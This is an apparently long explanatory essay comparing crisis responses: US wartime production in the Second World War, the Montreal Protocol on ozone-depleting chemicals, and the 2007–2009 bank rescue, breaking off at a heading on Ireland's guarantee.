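Firms were reluctant to build arms factories that might be worthless once the war ended, so in 1940 officials persuaded Congress to let firms write off the cost of a new munitions plant against tax over five years. After Pearl Harbor the government paid for most new factories itself. Field estimates that government-owned plant and equipment added 8% to the privately owned stock in manufacturing in 1941 and 50% in 1944.

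Nobody knew what a new bomber would cost to make in quantity, so a fixed price would have been risky for the manufacturer. Most aircraft contracts instead paid the firm's audited costs plus a fee per aircraft agreed in advance. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) notes that the law capped these fees, at 4% by the end of the war, and that most aircraft makers earned lower margins during the war than before or after it. The contracts were attractive mainly because they carried little risk and the orders were enormous.

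This spending raised incomes while the supply of consumer goods shrank, which would normally have driven up prices. In April 1942 the Office of Price Administration froze most prices at their March levels. Shoppers could then afford more than the shops had, so the government rationed scarce goods. It decided on nationwide petrol rationing in September 1942 and added shoes, meat and processed food the following spring. Petrol rationing also saved tyres, which were scarce because Japan had cut off nearly all of the US supply of natural rubber by April 1942, a risk that was widely foreseen, according to *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. Americans bore these controls fairly comfortably, and their total spending on consumer goods rose during the war, which Gropman describes as unique among the countries fighting it.

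| | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger cars built per month | 256,000 (November 1941) | 6,000 (March 1942) | FRED |
| Munitions output at constant prices | $31.6 billion (1942) | $56.4 billion (1943) | Landon-Lane and Rockoff |
| Armed forces | 330,000 (1939) | over 12 million (1945) | Field |
| Federal defence spending as a share of GDP | under 2% (1940) | about 37% (1944) | Federal budget tables |
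| All government purchases as a share of GDP | 9% (start of the war) | 44% (1945) | Ilzetzki |

In 1944 alone the aircraft industry built about twice the 50,000 planes that Roosevelt had asked for. Gropman nevertheless objects to calling American war production a "miracle". The United States had abundant raw materials, a large skilled workforce and two oceans between its factories and enemy bombers. British and Soviet industry also performed very well while under attack.

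### Liberty ships and Willow Run

American yards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, which were plain cargo vessels. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took 244 days from keel laying in April 1941 to delivery that December. By 1943 a typical ship took about 40 days. Yards welded large sections separately, then lifted them into place, so that many crews could work on one ship at the same time.

Building time can fall simply because a yard puts more workers on each ship, so hours of labour are a better measure of learning. Robert Lucas's *Making a Miracle* (1993) cites a wartime study by Allan Searle, which found that the labour needed per ship fell by 12 to 24% each time a yard doubled the number of ships it had built. That number doubles five times between the first ship and the 32nd. With a 12% fall per doubling, the 32nd ship would need 0.88⁵, or about 53%, of the labour needed for the first.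 With a 24% fall, it would need about 25%.

Peter Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that much of this improvement came from investment in better equipment rather than from learning. A smaller part came from building ships of lower quality, some of whose hulls cracked.

Ford's experience with bombers was much less smooth. In the spring of 1941 the company began building a huge plant at Willow Run, Michigan, to produce the four-engined B-24 on an assembly line at a rate of one an hour. By the end of 1942 it had completed only 56. Ford had invested in heavy tools suited to long runs of identical parts, but the Army kept asking for design changes. One remedy, used across the industry, was for the military to buy standard aircraft and alter them afterwards at separate centres. There was also little housing near the plant, so workers were hard to find and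 keep. Willow Run approached its target of a bomber an hour in 1944, about three years after construction started.

Ford had more experience of mass production than almost any other company, as well as money and a willing customer, yet it needed three years to reach full speed on a complicated product. The shipyards did better partly because the Liberty ship was simple and its design hardly changed.

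### What economists dispute

If the extra output came mainly from workers and factories left idle by the Depression, a country with full employment could not expect to repeat it. Economists disagree about how much idle labour remained by late 1941. Gropman counts 5 million unemployed at the end of that year, while Ilzetzki describes the economy as close to full employment. Rockoff (1995), in *From Plowshares to Swords*, argues that idle resources were important before the country entered the war but relatively unimportant afterwards. Since about 95% of the spending came after Pearl Harbor, unemployment probably explains only a modest part of the extra output.

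Ilzetzki tested whether higher demand made factories more productive, using monthly records from 61 aircraft plants. The government sent orders to the plants it expected to do well, so Ilzetzki measured the demand on each production line by how many aircraft of the same broad type all the other plants were building. The military's choice between fighters and bombers depended on strategy, not on how efficient a particular factory was. A 1% increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of 1% in the average plant. The gains over the following year were 60 to 100% greater in plants that had been working closest to their limits. Managers under pressure replaced production done almost by hand with assembly lines, gave more work to subcontractors and reduced absenteeism.

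In manufacturing as a whole, by contrast, productivity fell, according to Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. Total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, had grown by about 3% a year between 1929 and 1941. It then fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948, ending roughly 9% lower. The fall was steeper during the war itself, at 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945.

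Both findings can be true. Suppose a plant builds B-24s more cheaply every month, then stops to retool for the larger B-29, which costs far more at first. Productivity rises on each production line, yet the plant may be no more efficient at the end than at the beginning. Whether its efficiency has improved depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. A B-29 cost about three times as much, and there was no market to establish whether it was three times as good. Field's comparison of 1941 with 1948 largely avoids this problem because both were, in economic terms, peacetime years.

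Economists disagree about whether the gains lasted. Robert Gordon has argued that the war was perhaps the most important cause of the rapid productivity growth of the mid-twentieth century, a view summarised in Nintil's *Was World War II good for growth*. Field replies that most of what firms learned was specific to products they soon stopped making. Ilzetzki finds that busy plants with large wartime output took out more patents in the following decade, which is some evidence for Gordon's view. On balance, Field has the better case about the economy as a whole. His argument hardly counts against the mobilization, because the government wanted weapons soon and was willing to waste labour and materials to get them.

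### Why the model is hard to transfer

Several conditions made the government's task easier. After Pearl Harbor the country had a named enemy, and few people disputed the danger. The federal government was practically the only buyer of munitions, so it could change what firms made by placing orders. Its contracts protected firms from loss.

Officials could also count the products. Every aircraft manufacturer sent a monthly report that included the hours of labour in the last plane it had delivered, and auditors checked the figures often. But counting had drawbacks. In October 1942 the War Production Board's planners complained that factories were well ahead of schedule on easy items and behind on the harder ones needed to complete a usable weapon.

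Most of these conditions already existed in 1941. The government was buying and counting weapons and offering generous terms to the firms that made them. It had the same president and many of the same officials, yet it would not halve car production. The main change in December was political. The attack ended the argument about whether the country should fight, and with it most of the resistance from business and Congress. The comparison is imperfect because factories begun in 1940 and 1941 were ready to produce by 1942, but this does not explain why officials stopped car sales within a month of the attack.

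Hugh Rockoff reached a similar conclusion in *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model for Coping with Climate Change* (2016). Rockoff found grounds for optimism in how the country had overcome shortages of shipping, aluminium and rubber without a major fall in living standards, but thought that the political consensus of the war years was unique and that this limited the model's practical use. Field also allows that the war may offer some hope on climate change, but warns about the confidence that victory gave American leaders, which may have contributed to the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961 and to the war in Vietnam.

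## 1974 to today: the Montreal Protocol and the ozone layer

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments have ended nearly all production of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Most of the great powers that could not agree on limits to atomic weapons in 1946 accepted these limits on a profitable industry, and later tightened them several times.

Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, makes up only about three in every ten million molecules in the atmosphere, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. But the ozone layer high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and cataracts. The main threat to it came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which chemists developed in 1928 as safe replacements for the dangerous gases then used in refrigerators. By the 1970s, manufacturers also used CFCs in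 spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids.

### From a theory to a treaty

In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a paper on what happens to CFCs in the atmosphere. The gases are so stable that almost nothing breaks them down near the ground, so they drift upwards for years until strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and then gives it up to a loose oxygen atom, which forms ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine to react again. A single chlorine atom can destroy more than 100,000 ozone molecules in this way. Molina and Rowland based their warning on laboratory chemistry and calculation, without any measurements of ozone loss.

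The United States acted fairly soon. Consumers were already buying fewer spray cans when Congress, in 1977, allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that could reasonably be expected to harm the ozone layer, without waiting for proof. In 1978 regulators banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans, which had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because other propellants were available and cheap. But their use in refrigeration, foam and electronics kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production had returned nearly to its 1974 level.

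The science also seemed to become less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed constant. Its estimate rose from about 7% in 1976 to over 16% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. Officials who wanted to wait for better evidence could point to the falling estimates.

Diplomacy also moved slowly. The UN Environment Programme agreed on a research plan in 1977, and treaty talks began in January 1982. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, later known as the Toronto Group, wanted everyone to ban CFCs in spray cans. The European Community wanted a cap on CFC production capacity. Each side was proposing what it had already done at home, and European factories had enough spare capacity to keep raising output under the cap. Since neither side would give way, the Vienna Convention of March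 1985 committed its members to research and cooperation but required no cuts. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) notes that the Toronto Group also put forward a resolution calling for talks on a further agreement with controls.

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% in the Antarctic spring. No computer model had predicted this "ozone hole". Negotiations resumed in December 1986. The Americans sought cuts of up to 95%, the Europeans wanted little more than a freeze, and they settled near the middle. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989 and required cuts of 20% from 1993 and 50% from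 1998.

Governments soon decided that this was too weak. In London in 1990, they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000 and added other chemicals to the list. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date forward to 1996 and added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the milder substitutes that many firms had since adopted.

| Step | Time from Molina and Rowland's paper | Time from the ozone hole paper |
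|---|---|---|
| American ban on CFCs in spray cans, 1978 | about 4 years | before it |
| Vienna Convention, March 1985 | 10 years 9 months | before it |
| Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years 3 months | 2 years 4 months |
| First limit takes effect, July 1989 | 15 years | 4 years 2 months |
| London phase-out agreed, June 1990 | 16 years | 5 years 1 month |
| Copenhagen amendment, November 1992 | 18 years 5 months | 7 years 6 months |

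The international response was slow, taking 13 years from the first credible warning in 1974 to agree on a treaty, compared with about two and a half for Roosevelt to back the atomic bomb. It looks quick only if measured from 1985. The delay did lasting harm because CFCs stay in the air for decades, and those released before the treaty went on destroying ozone long after it. One government acting at home needed only about four years, but it restricted the use of CFCs that was easiest to give up.

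### Did the ozone hole cause the treaty?

In the usual account, the alarming discovery of the ozone hole pushed the world to act. IISD says the hole spurred governments to agree to the Protocol, and *Lessons from Ozone*, a blog post from May 2026, says the industry's resistance collapsed within two years of the discovery. If this account is right, the Protocol would be a good example of a warning shot that led to action.

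Two leading histories, Richard Benedick's *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) and Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), give the Antarctic ozone hole little direct influence on the 1987 agreement. Benedick, who led the American delegation, maintained that the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody knew what caused it. Some scientists blamed CFCs, but others suspected changes in air movement over Antarctica or the solar cycle.

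The dates mostly support Benedick and Parson. Governments called for talks on controls in March 1985, before the discovery of the ozone hole was public. The flights that linked the hole to chlorine left from southern Chile in August and September 1987, and scientists released the first results about two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel organised by NASA confirmed the link and reported ozone losses over the populated Northern Hemisphere.

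Parson gives more credit to a large scientific assessment that NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies published in early 1986. The Academy's reassuring estimates had assumed constant emissions. The assessment showed that serious ozone loss was likely if emissions kept growing, and production had started growing again. It also gave governments a common account of the science, so a delegation could no longer pick the national study it preferred.

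American law also put pressure on the talks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to regulate further under the 1977 act, and the settlement required the agency to decide by late 1987 whether to do so. American firms therefore faced the prospect of strict rules at home while their European competitors had none. Standing authority mattered here because Congress had granted the power ten years before, and a private group could sue to have it used.

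Benedick was a diplomat, so he had a reason to emphasise diplomacy over luck. The hole probably also influenced ministers and voters who were reading about it in the newspapers, whatever the delegates agreed to discuss. Some treaty seems likely even without the hole, though perhaps a weaker or later one. The hole had a much clearer effect after scientists settled its cause in March 1988. Over the next 27 months, governments went from agreeing to a cut of half to agreeing to a complete phase-out.

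The Protocol is a better precedent for the hopeful argument in one respect, because governments accepted costly limits before anyone had proved the harm. But those limits only cut CFCs by 50% over a decade, and governments agreed to phase them out completely only once they had proof.

### DuPont and the substitutes

Another common story is that DuPont supported the treaty because it already had profitable substitutes ready. DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford, was the largest producer of CFCs and made about a quarter of the world's supply.

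DuPont said publicly in 1975 that it would stop making CFCs if a worldwide scientific consensus emerged and regulators acted. *Lessons from Ozone* suggests that the company never expected this condition to be met. Meanwhile, the manufacturers' trade group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, told Congress that a ban would eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs.

DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. Its chemists had identified several candidates by then, but the company had no commercial process for making the most promising ones, had not finished testing them for toxicity, and expected them to cost several times as much as CFCs. No customer would pay that while CFCs were legal. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

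In September 1986 the Alliance and DuPont endorsed international limits on the growth of CFCs. The most likely reason is that American firms expected rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face them too. They asked only for slower growth, well short of what the treaty would require. On 4 March 1988, six months after the signing, DuPont's chairman wrote to three senators refusing to end production. The NASA panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. It closed its last CFC plant in 1999, according to IISD.

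DuPont's refusal in early March would be hard to explain if it had been holding a profitable replacement in reserve. But the story is partly true. DuPont could survive without CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and a large chemical firm could expect to do well in a market for new and more expensive products. *Lessons from Ozone* points out that the substitutes DuPont had called impossible became practical soon after the signing. Regulation came before the technology, but the companies that lost the old market were well placed to win the new one, unlike car dealers in 1942.

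### How the treaty works

Hundreds of millions of refrigerators and spray cans were releasing CFCs, and no inspector could have measured the leak from each. The treaty instead limits what countries make and buy. Very few factories made the chemicals: one source that the Stimson Center cites counted only 15 manufacturers. Every government reports its figures each year, and the treaty defines a country's consumption as

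consumption = production + imports − exports.

Each quantity is in tonnes multiplied by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage that a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-12 has a value of 1.0, CFC-113 of 0.8 and CFC-115 of 0.6. Suppose that a country makes 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113, imports 1,000 tonnes of CFC-115 and exports 2,000 tonnes of CFC-12. Its consumption is

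(10,000 × 1.0) + (5,000 × 0.8) + (1,000 × 0.6) − (2,000 × 1.0) = 12,600 weighted tonnes.

A 50% cut would bring this down to 6,300, and the government could choose how to get there. Giving up 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 would count as much as giving up 1,250 tonnes of CFC-113, so a country could keep the uses that were hardest to replace. The formula also settled a dispute between exporters and importers. A limit on production alone would have let producing countries keep their output for themselves and leave importers short. Because the formula subtracts exports from a country's total, producers had no reason to cut off their foreign customers first. The treaty also limits production separately.

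Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing ozone-depleting chemicals from countries outside the treaty and, from 1993, to stop exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. These rules made it pointless for a CFC company to move to a country that had not joined. The rules became more severe as membership grew, because outsiders had fewer countries left to trade with.

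The protocol let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person delay each step by ten years. Americans at the time used more than a kilogram each. The concession was risky because China and India together had nearly 1.9 billion people. At 0.3 kilograms each, they would have used over 550,000 tonnes a year, about half of world consumption in 1986. Both countries stayed out at first, objecting that rich countries had caused the damage. India also worried about depending on foreign firms for the new technology.

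At the London meeting, the parties answered them by creating the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. A committee of seven rich and seven developing countries runs the fund, and decisions need a majority of each group. By November 2023 contributions had reached $5 billion. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, though $335 million of that was left over from earlier years. *Lessons from Ozone* argues that the fund does more than any other part of the treaty. That is plausible for China and India but less so for the early cuts, which fell almost entirely on rich countries.

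Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years. If the parties then want faster cuts in a chemical already on the list, they can adopt an "adjustment" by a two-thirds vote, and it binds every member after six months without new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. This let governments begin with a modest treaty that most could accept, then strengthen it as substitutes appeared and the evidence grew.

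Countries that miss a target under the Montreal Protocol usually report it themselves, and a ten-member committee works out a plan with them. The parties can suspend a member's trading rights under the treaty, but they prefer to offer help and publish the names of countries that are behind. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. The other parties restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals, foreign donors paid to shut its factories, and production ended in 2000, almost five years late. The parties still use the procedure, and adopted nine decisions under it in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

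### Why countries kept to it

International limits usually suffer from free riding. If ten identical countries each pay 5 to make a cut that is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it, each gains 10 and ends up 5 better off. But if one country makes no cut and the other nine do, it gains 9 and pays nothing. Every government has the same incentive, so the agreement is likely to collapse.

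If each cut were worth 6 to the country making it, the temptation would disappear, because the country would have a net gain from cutting even if no other country did. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), used the EPA's figures to show that the United States was in this position. The amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars and count only costs and benefits to the United States.

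| | All parties follow the Protocol | The United States makes the same cuts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,363 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,342 |

Acting alone would have returned about $65 for every dollar spent. Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century and a half, so it depended heavily on assumptions about the distant future and on the value the EPA gave to a life. The conclusion doesn't depend on getting these right, though. The agency could have overstated the benefits of acting alone sixtyfold and the cuts would still have paid for themselves. An economic review inside the Reagan administration in 1987 also found the benefits far greater than the costs, which helped supporters of the treaty overcome opponents in the cabinet. (Similar calculations made the Kyoto Protocol on climate change look like a bad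 bargain for the United States.)

The United States still needed the treaty, because American cuts alone would only have delayed the damage as use elsewhere kept growing. In the table, other countries' participation is worth more than $2.2 trillion to the United States. Some countries had less to gain than the United States did. Poorer countries had more urgent uses for their money, and people with darker skin have a much lower risk of skin cancer. The fund reduced these countries' cost of joining, and the trade rules penalized them for staying out. Barrett gives the trade rules much of the credit for turning a treaty among willing countries into a nearly universal one. The threat to restrict trade was also credible, because restrictions protected members' own firms from competitors that had not made the cuts.

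Neither side could safely go first under the Baruch Plan in 1946, but a country could safely cut its CFCs before others did. Doing so cost it a little money and reduced its number of cancers.

This is a better explanation of why the treaty held than of why it took so long. If the EPA's figures were even roughly right, strict limits would have been well worth their cost in 1977 too, but the United States restricted CFCs only in spray cans. Governments had to learn what their interests were before they could act on them, and that took more than a decade.

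### The return of CFC-11

The treaty's reporting system relies largely on governments to be truthful about what their factories make. Its first serious test came after the phase-out was supposed to be over. Developing countries had to end their own CFC production by 2010, and reported production of CFC-11, a gas that foam makers had used heavily, was close to zero.

Scientists can check such reports against measurements of the air. Sunlight destroys roughly 2% of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year. Without new emissions, the concentration would fall at that rate, so scientists can estimate emissions from how much more slowly it falls. Old foam and equipment still leak CFC-11, but these emissions should have been shrinking. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated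 that emissions had risen by some 13,000 tonnes a year, or about 25%. Leaks from old products could not easily explain the increase, so somebody was probably making the gas again.

Two separate investigations pointed to China. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and many admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues published measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which receive air from eastern China. They combined the readings with models of the wind and traced an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year, largely to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The stations were too far from most other countries for the researchers to locate the rest.

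The Chinese government inspected foam makers, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted some of those responsible. By 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the rise, and most of the illegal production seems to have ended. The episode was short, so little ozone was lost.

The detection was impressive, but it took about five years and succeeded partly because of where the stations happened to be. Some regions are still poorly covered. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties discussed adding monitoring stations there but, the Ozone Secretariat reports, failed to agree on how to run them. They also considered another mismatch, between the reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. They asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily. HFC-23 is a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC). Industry adopted many HFCs because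 they spare the ozone layer, but they turned out to warm the climate, and in 2016 the parties agreed to reduce them as well.

### Recovery

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Secretariat's count. The ozone layer is responding slowly, and the weather can hide the trend in any one year. The Antarctic hole of 2025 was among the weakest since 1992, according to the WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the large hole to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, and says it would have been one to two million square miles larger if levels of the chemicals were still as high as in 2000.

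An official scientific assessment appears every four years, and the next full report is due at the end of 2026. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* summarises the projections in the 2022 assessment. If current policies continue, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning.

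The treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products may delay recovery. Negotiators allowed it because they expected only about 0.5% of the chemicals to escape and thought that this use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Communications* which found that the use has instead grown by 163% since 2000 and that about 3.6% escapes. At current rates, the leaks could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. The parties discussed the exemption in November 2025 but could not agree on what to do about it.

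## 2007 to 2010: the rescue of the banks

In 2008 the United States passed a law providing $700 billion for the financial system 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Other rich countries moved at a similar pace. By comparison, governments took 13 years to agree on limits to CFCs. The bank rescue is the main precedent for a state rescue. Central banks and finance ministries had used most of the methods before.

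### How a bank fails and how a state can save it

A bank borrows money that its creditors can mostly withdraw at short notice, and lends it out for years. Suppose a bank has made loans worth 100 and owes 92 to depositors and other creditors. The remaining 8, which belongs to the shareholders, is its capital. If some borrowers default and the loans fall in value to 95, the capital shrinks to 3, but the bank can still repay its creditors in full. If the loans fall to 90, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

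In a *bank run*, creditors who fear that a bank is insolvent all try to withdraw their money at once. The bank cannot demand early repayment of its mortgages, so it has to sell them in a hurry, perhaps raising only 85 for loans worth 100. A run can ruin a bank that would otherwise have paid everyone, so each creditor has a reason to run if the others might.

A central bank can lend the bank enough cash to meet the withdrawals, with the bank's loans as security. The state can also issue a *guarantee*, a promise to pay the creditors if the bank cannot, which removes their reason to run. A guarantee costs nothing when it is issued, but the state takes on any losses that emerge later. Neither measure works for long if the loans really are bad. The state may then make a *capital injection*, usually by buying new shares in the bank. In the example, an injection of 5 would raise the capital from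 3 back to 8. Supervisors can also use a *stress test* to estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession and how much capital it would have left.

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, routinely lends to ordinary banks. Liang and Metrick (2018), in *The 2007-2009 Financial Crisis*, list lending to other institutions in extreme circumstances among its existing powers. This power comes from section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932. It allowed the Fed, in "unusual and exigent circumstances", to lend to almost any firm that could not borrow elsewhere, provided the firm offered adequate security. This standing authority was unusually broad, but it covered only loans, so the Fed could not buy a firm's shares or cover its losses.

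### From the first strains to Lehman

Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warned a meeting of central bankers in August 2005 that new financial products might have made a severe crisis more likely. Henry Paulson, who became US Treasury secretary in July 2006, told his staff that summer to prepare for a financial shock. Phillip Swagel, then a senior Treasury official, later wrote in *The Financial Crisis* (2009) that the staff considered terrorist attacks, blackouts and the failure of a large financial firm, but thought none of them imminent. Paulson also asked Congress in autumn 2006 to strengthen the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that owned or guaranteed trillions of dollars of American mortgages, but the bill to do so failed.

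In August 2007 investors stopped buying some kinds of short-term debt backed by mortgages and other loans. House prices were falling, and banks had bundled mortgages into such complicated securities that nobody could easily tell who would bear the losses. In September British savers queued to withdraw their money from the mortgage lender Northern Rock until the government guaranteed their deposits.

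Paulson urged American banks to raise more capital. Financial firms raised more than $83 billion in the second half of 2007, according to three of his former officials (Jester, Nason and Norton 2018, *Bank Capital, Phase 1*). But most executives Paulson approached privately resisted, because issuing new shares would dilute the existing owners and might make the firm look weak. He had no power to compel them. He also asked three large banks to set up a fund of at least $75 billion to buy troubled assets, but the banks could not agree on prices.

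In mid-March 2008 creditors stopped lending to Bear Stearns, another investment bank. Over a weekend, the Fed used section 13(3) to help JPMorgan Chase buy it and accepted most of the risk on a portfolio of about $29 billion.

### The "Break the Glass" memo

After Bear Stearns, Swagel and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo on what to do if the whole system began to fail. They went through more than a dozen drafts, and in April they and Paulson took it to the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*. The memo was a forerunner of the standby plans that some people want for an AI emergency. It gave the government four options: buy the banks' bad assets, insure them, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a federal guarantee. Swagel and Kashkari envisaged a fund of $500 billion.

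Swagel gives several reasons why the Treasury did not ask Congress for the money. The economy was still growing, and households were only beginning to receive nearly $100 billion in tax rebates that Congress had approved in February. Democratic leaders in Congress distrusted the Bush administration. Swagel also could not imagine Congress creating such a fund without the Treasury having to use it immediately. Officials thought they could get the powers only by telling Congress that the system was on the verge of collapse, and "by then it could well be too late". Jester and colleagues add that a failed request might have set off the collapse.

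Forecasts gave Congress little reason to hurry. In the summer of 2008 the Congressional Budget Office expected unemployment to reach only 6.2% in 2009, but it had passed 8% by February of that year. A former Fed governor recalls in *Over the Cliff* (2024) that in the summer of 2008 there was even talk of raising interest rates to contain inflation.

Congress did act quickly for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. On 13 July 2008, with their shares falling, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked for authority to lend to both companies and invest in them. Congress granted it within 17 days and also passed the stronger regulation it had failed to pass in 2006. On 7 September the government took control of both companies and promised each up to $100 billion.

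### Lehman, AIG and the vote in Congress

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 after failing to find a buyer. Paulson and Bernanke said they had no authority to save it because it was insolvent, so a loan would not have been enough. Swagel concedes that the Fed could in principle have lent against some of Lehman's remaining assets, which might have allowed a more orderly collapse. Some economists, including Laurence Ball, think the government should have rescued the firm. On 16 September the Fed lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had $1 trillion in assets and had insured investments across the financial system.

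Treasury officials had not foreseen how far the panic would spread. Many people treated money market funds like bank accounts, but one fund lost so much on Lehman's debt that its shares fell below their usual price of $1. Investors then withdrew about $200 billion from money market funds in two weeks. The funds had been lending to large companies, some of which told the Treasury that they might be unable to pay their staff. On 19 September the Treasury guaranteed the funds.

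Paulson and Bernanke went to congressional leaders on 18 September, and two days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. The proposal became the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). On 29 September the House of Representatives rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205. American shares fell by almost 9% that day, losing more than $1 trillion in value. On 3 October the House approved an amended version by 263 to 171.

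Swagel was defending Treasury's decisions, and admits that his account may seem self-serving. But the first House vote supports his claim that Congress would have refused in April, since a majority voted no even after Lehman failed. The July law is a partial exception, which suggests that Congress could act before a collapse when the danger concerned two named companies that home buyers depended on. Waiting also did damage. Paulson and Bernanke had to frighten Congress to get the bank rescue law, and Swagel thinks their warnings and the failed vote helped persuade families and firms to stop spending.

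### Buying stakes in the banks

The British government was the first to announce a broad plan to put capital into banks. On 8 October 2008 it offered up to £50 billion, along with loans and guarantees, and on 13 October it committed £37 billion to three large banks. Several other European governments bought bank shares the same day, as PBS News Hour (2008) reported.

By then the US Treasury had dropped its plan to start by buying bad assets, the purpose for which it had sought the money. It would have had to value more than 20,000 different mortgage securities, and officials expected to need until December to hold even a test auction of a few hundred million dollars' worth. Buying shares was simpler, and Jester and colleagues estimated that a dollar of new capital could support $8 to $12 of lending, whereas a dollar spent on assets bought only a dollar's worth. The law allowed the change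 because the Treasury had obtained a definition of "troubled assets" broad enough to include shares.

Officials designed the programme in the ten days after the law passed. It offered banks $250 billion, of which the first nine took $125 billion, according to The Washington Times (2008). When Paulson (2008) announced it on 14 October, he called government ownership "objectionable to most Americans – me included". The Treasury could not force any bank to take part, so it made the terms attractive. It bought shares without ordinary voting rights that paid a 5% dividend for five years and 9% after that. Private investors would have demanded more than 5%. At the same time, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guaranteed new bank debt. Nearly 700 lenders eventually took capital, according to Brookings (2018).

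The memo helped less than its name suggests. It gave officials a list of options that they already understood, but Paulson preferred asset purchases, and nobody had worked out how to carry them out quickly. Officials worked out the detailed terms for the capital injections in four days in October. The law's broad wording was at least as useful as the memo, because it let the Treasury switch from asset purchases to capital injections.

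The October measures calmed the banks, but investors still doubted the banks' soundness. In February 2009 the US Treasury's *Financial Stability Plan* (2009) announced a stress test to establish which banks could keep lending through a severe downturn. The Fed examined the 19 largest and published its results on 7 May. It projected losses of about $600 billion in a deeper recession and told ten of the banks to raise about $75 billion in capital between them. Most of the ten raised it from private investors. The test reassured investors partly because the government had promised to supply any capital that a bank could not raise itself, so a bad result did not have to start a run.

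International action also came fairly soon. At the G20 summit in London on 2 April 2009, leaders of the main economies announced $1.1 trillion for international lending and trade, though they had already promised some of it. The largest part went to the IMF. The leaders also set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate regulation, but did not give it power to bind its members.

### How fast the response was

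If the law of 3 October 2008 counts as the first large action, it came 18 days after the trigger, Lehman's failure. It came just over three years after the first credible warning, if Rajan's speech counts as that warning, or about 27 months after Paulson's instruction to his staff.

Lehman's failure is the better starting date because most officials and forecasters still expected a modest slowdown until then. Counting from August 2007 is also defensible, and gives seven months to the rescue of Bear Stearns and 14 to the law. Rajan's warning did not identify a date or the firms that would fail, so for most of the three years that followed, there was no threat clear enough for Congress to act on.

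### Ireland's guarantee

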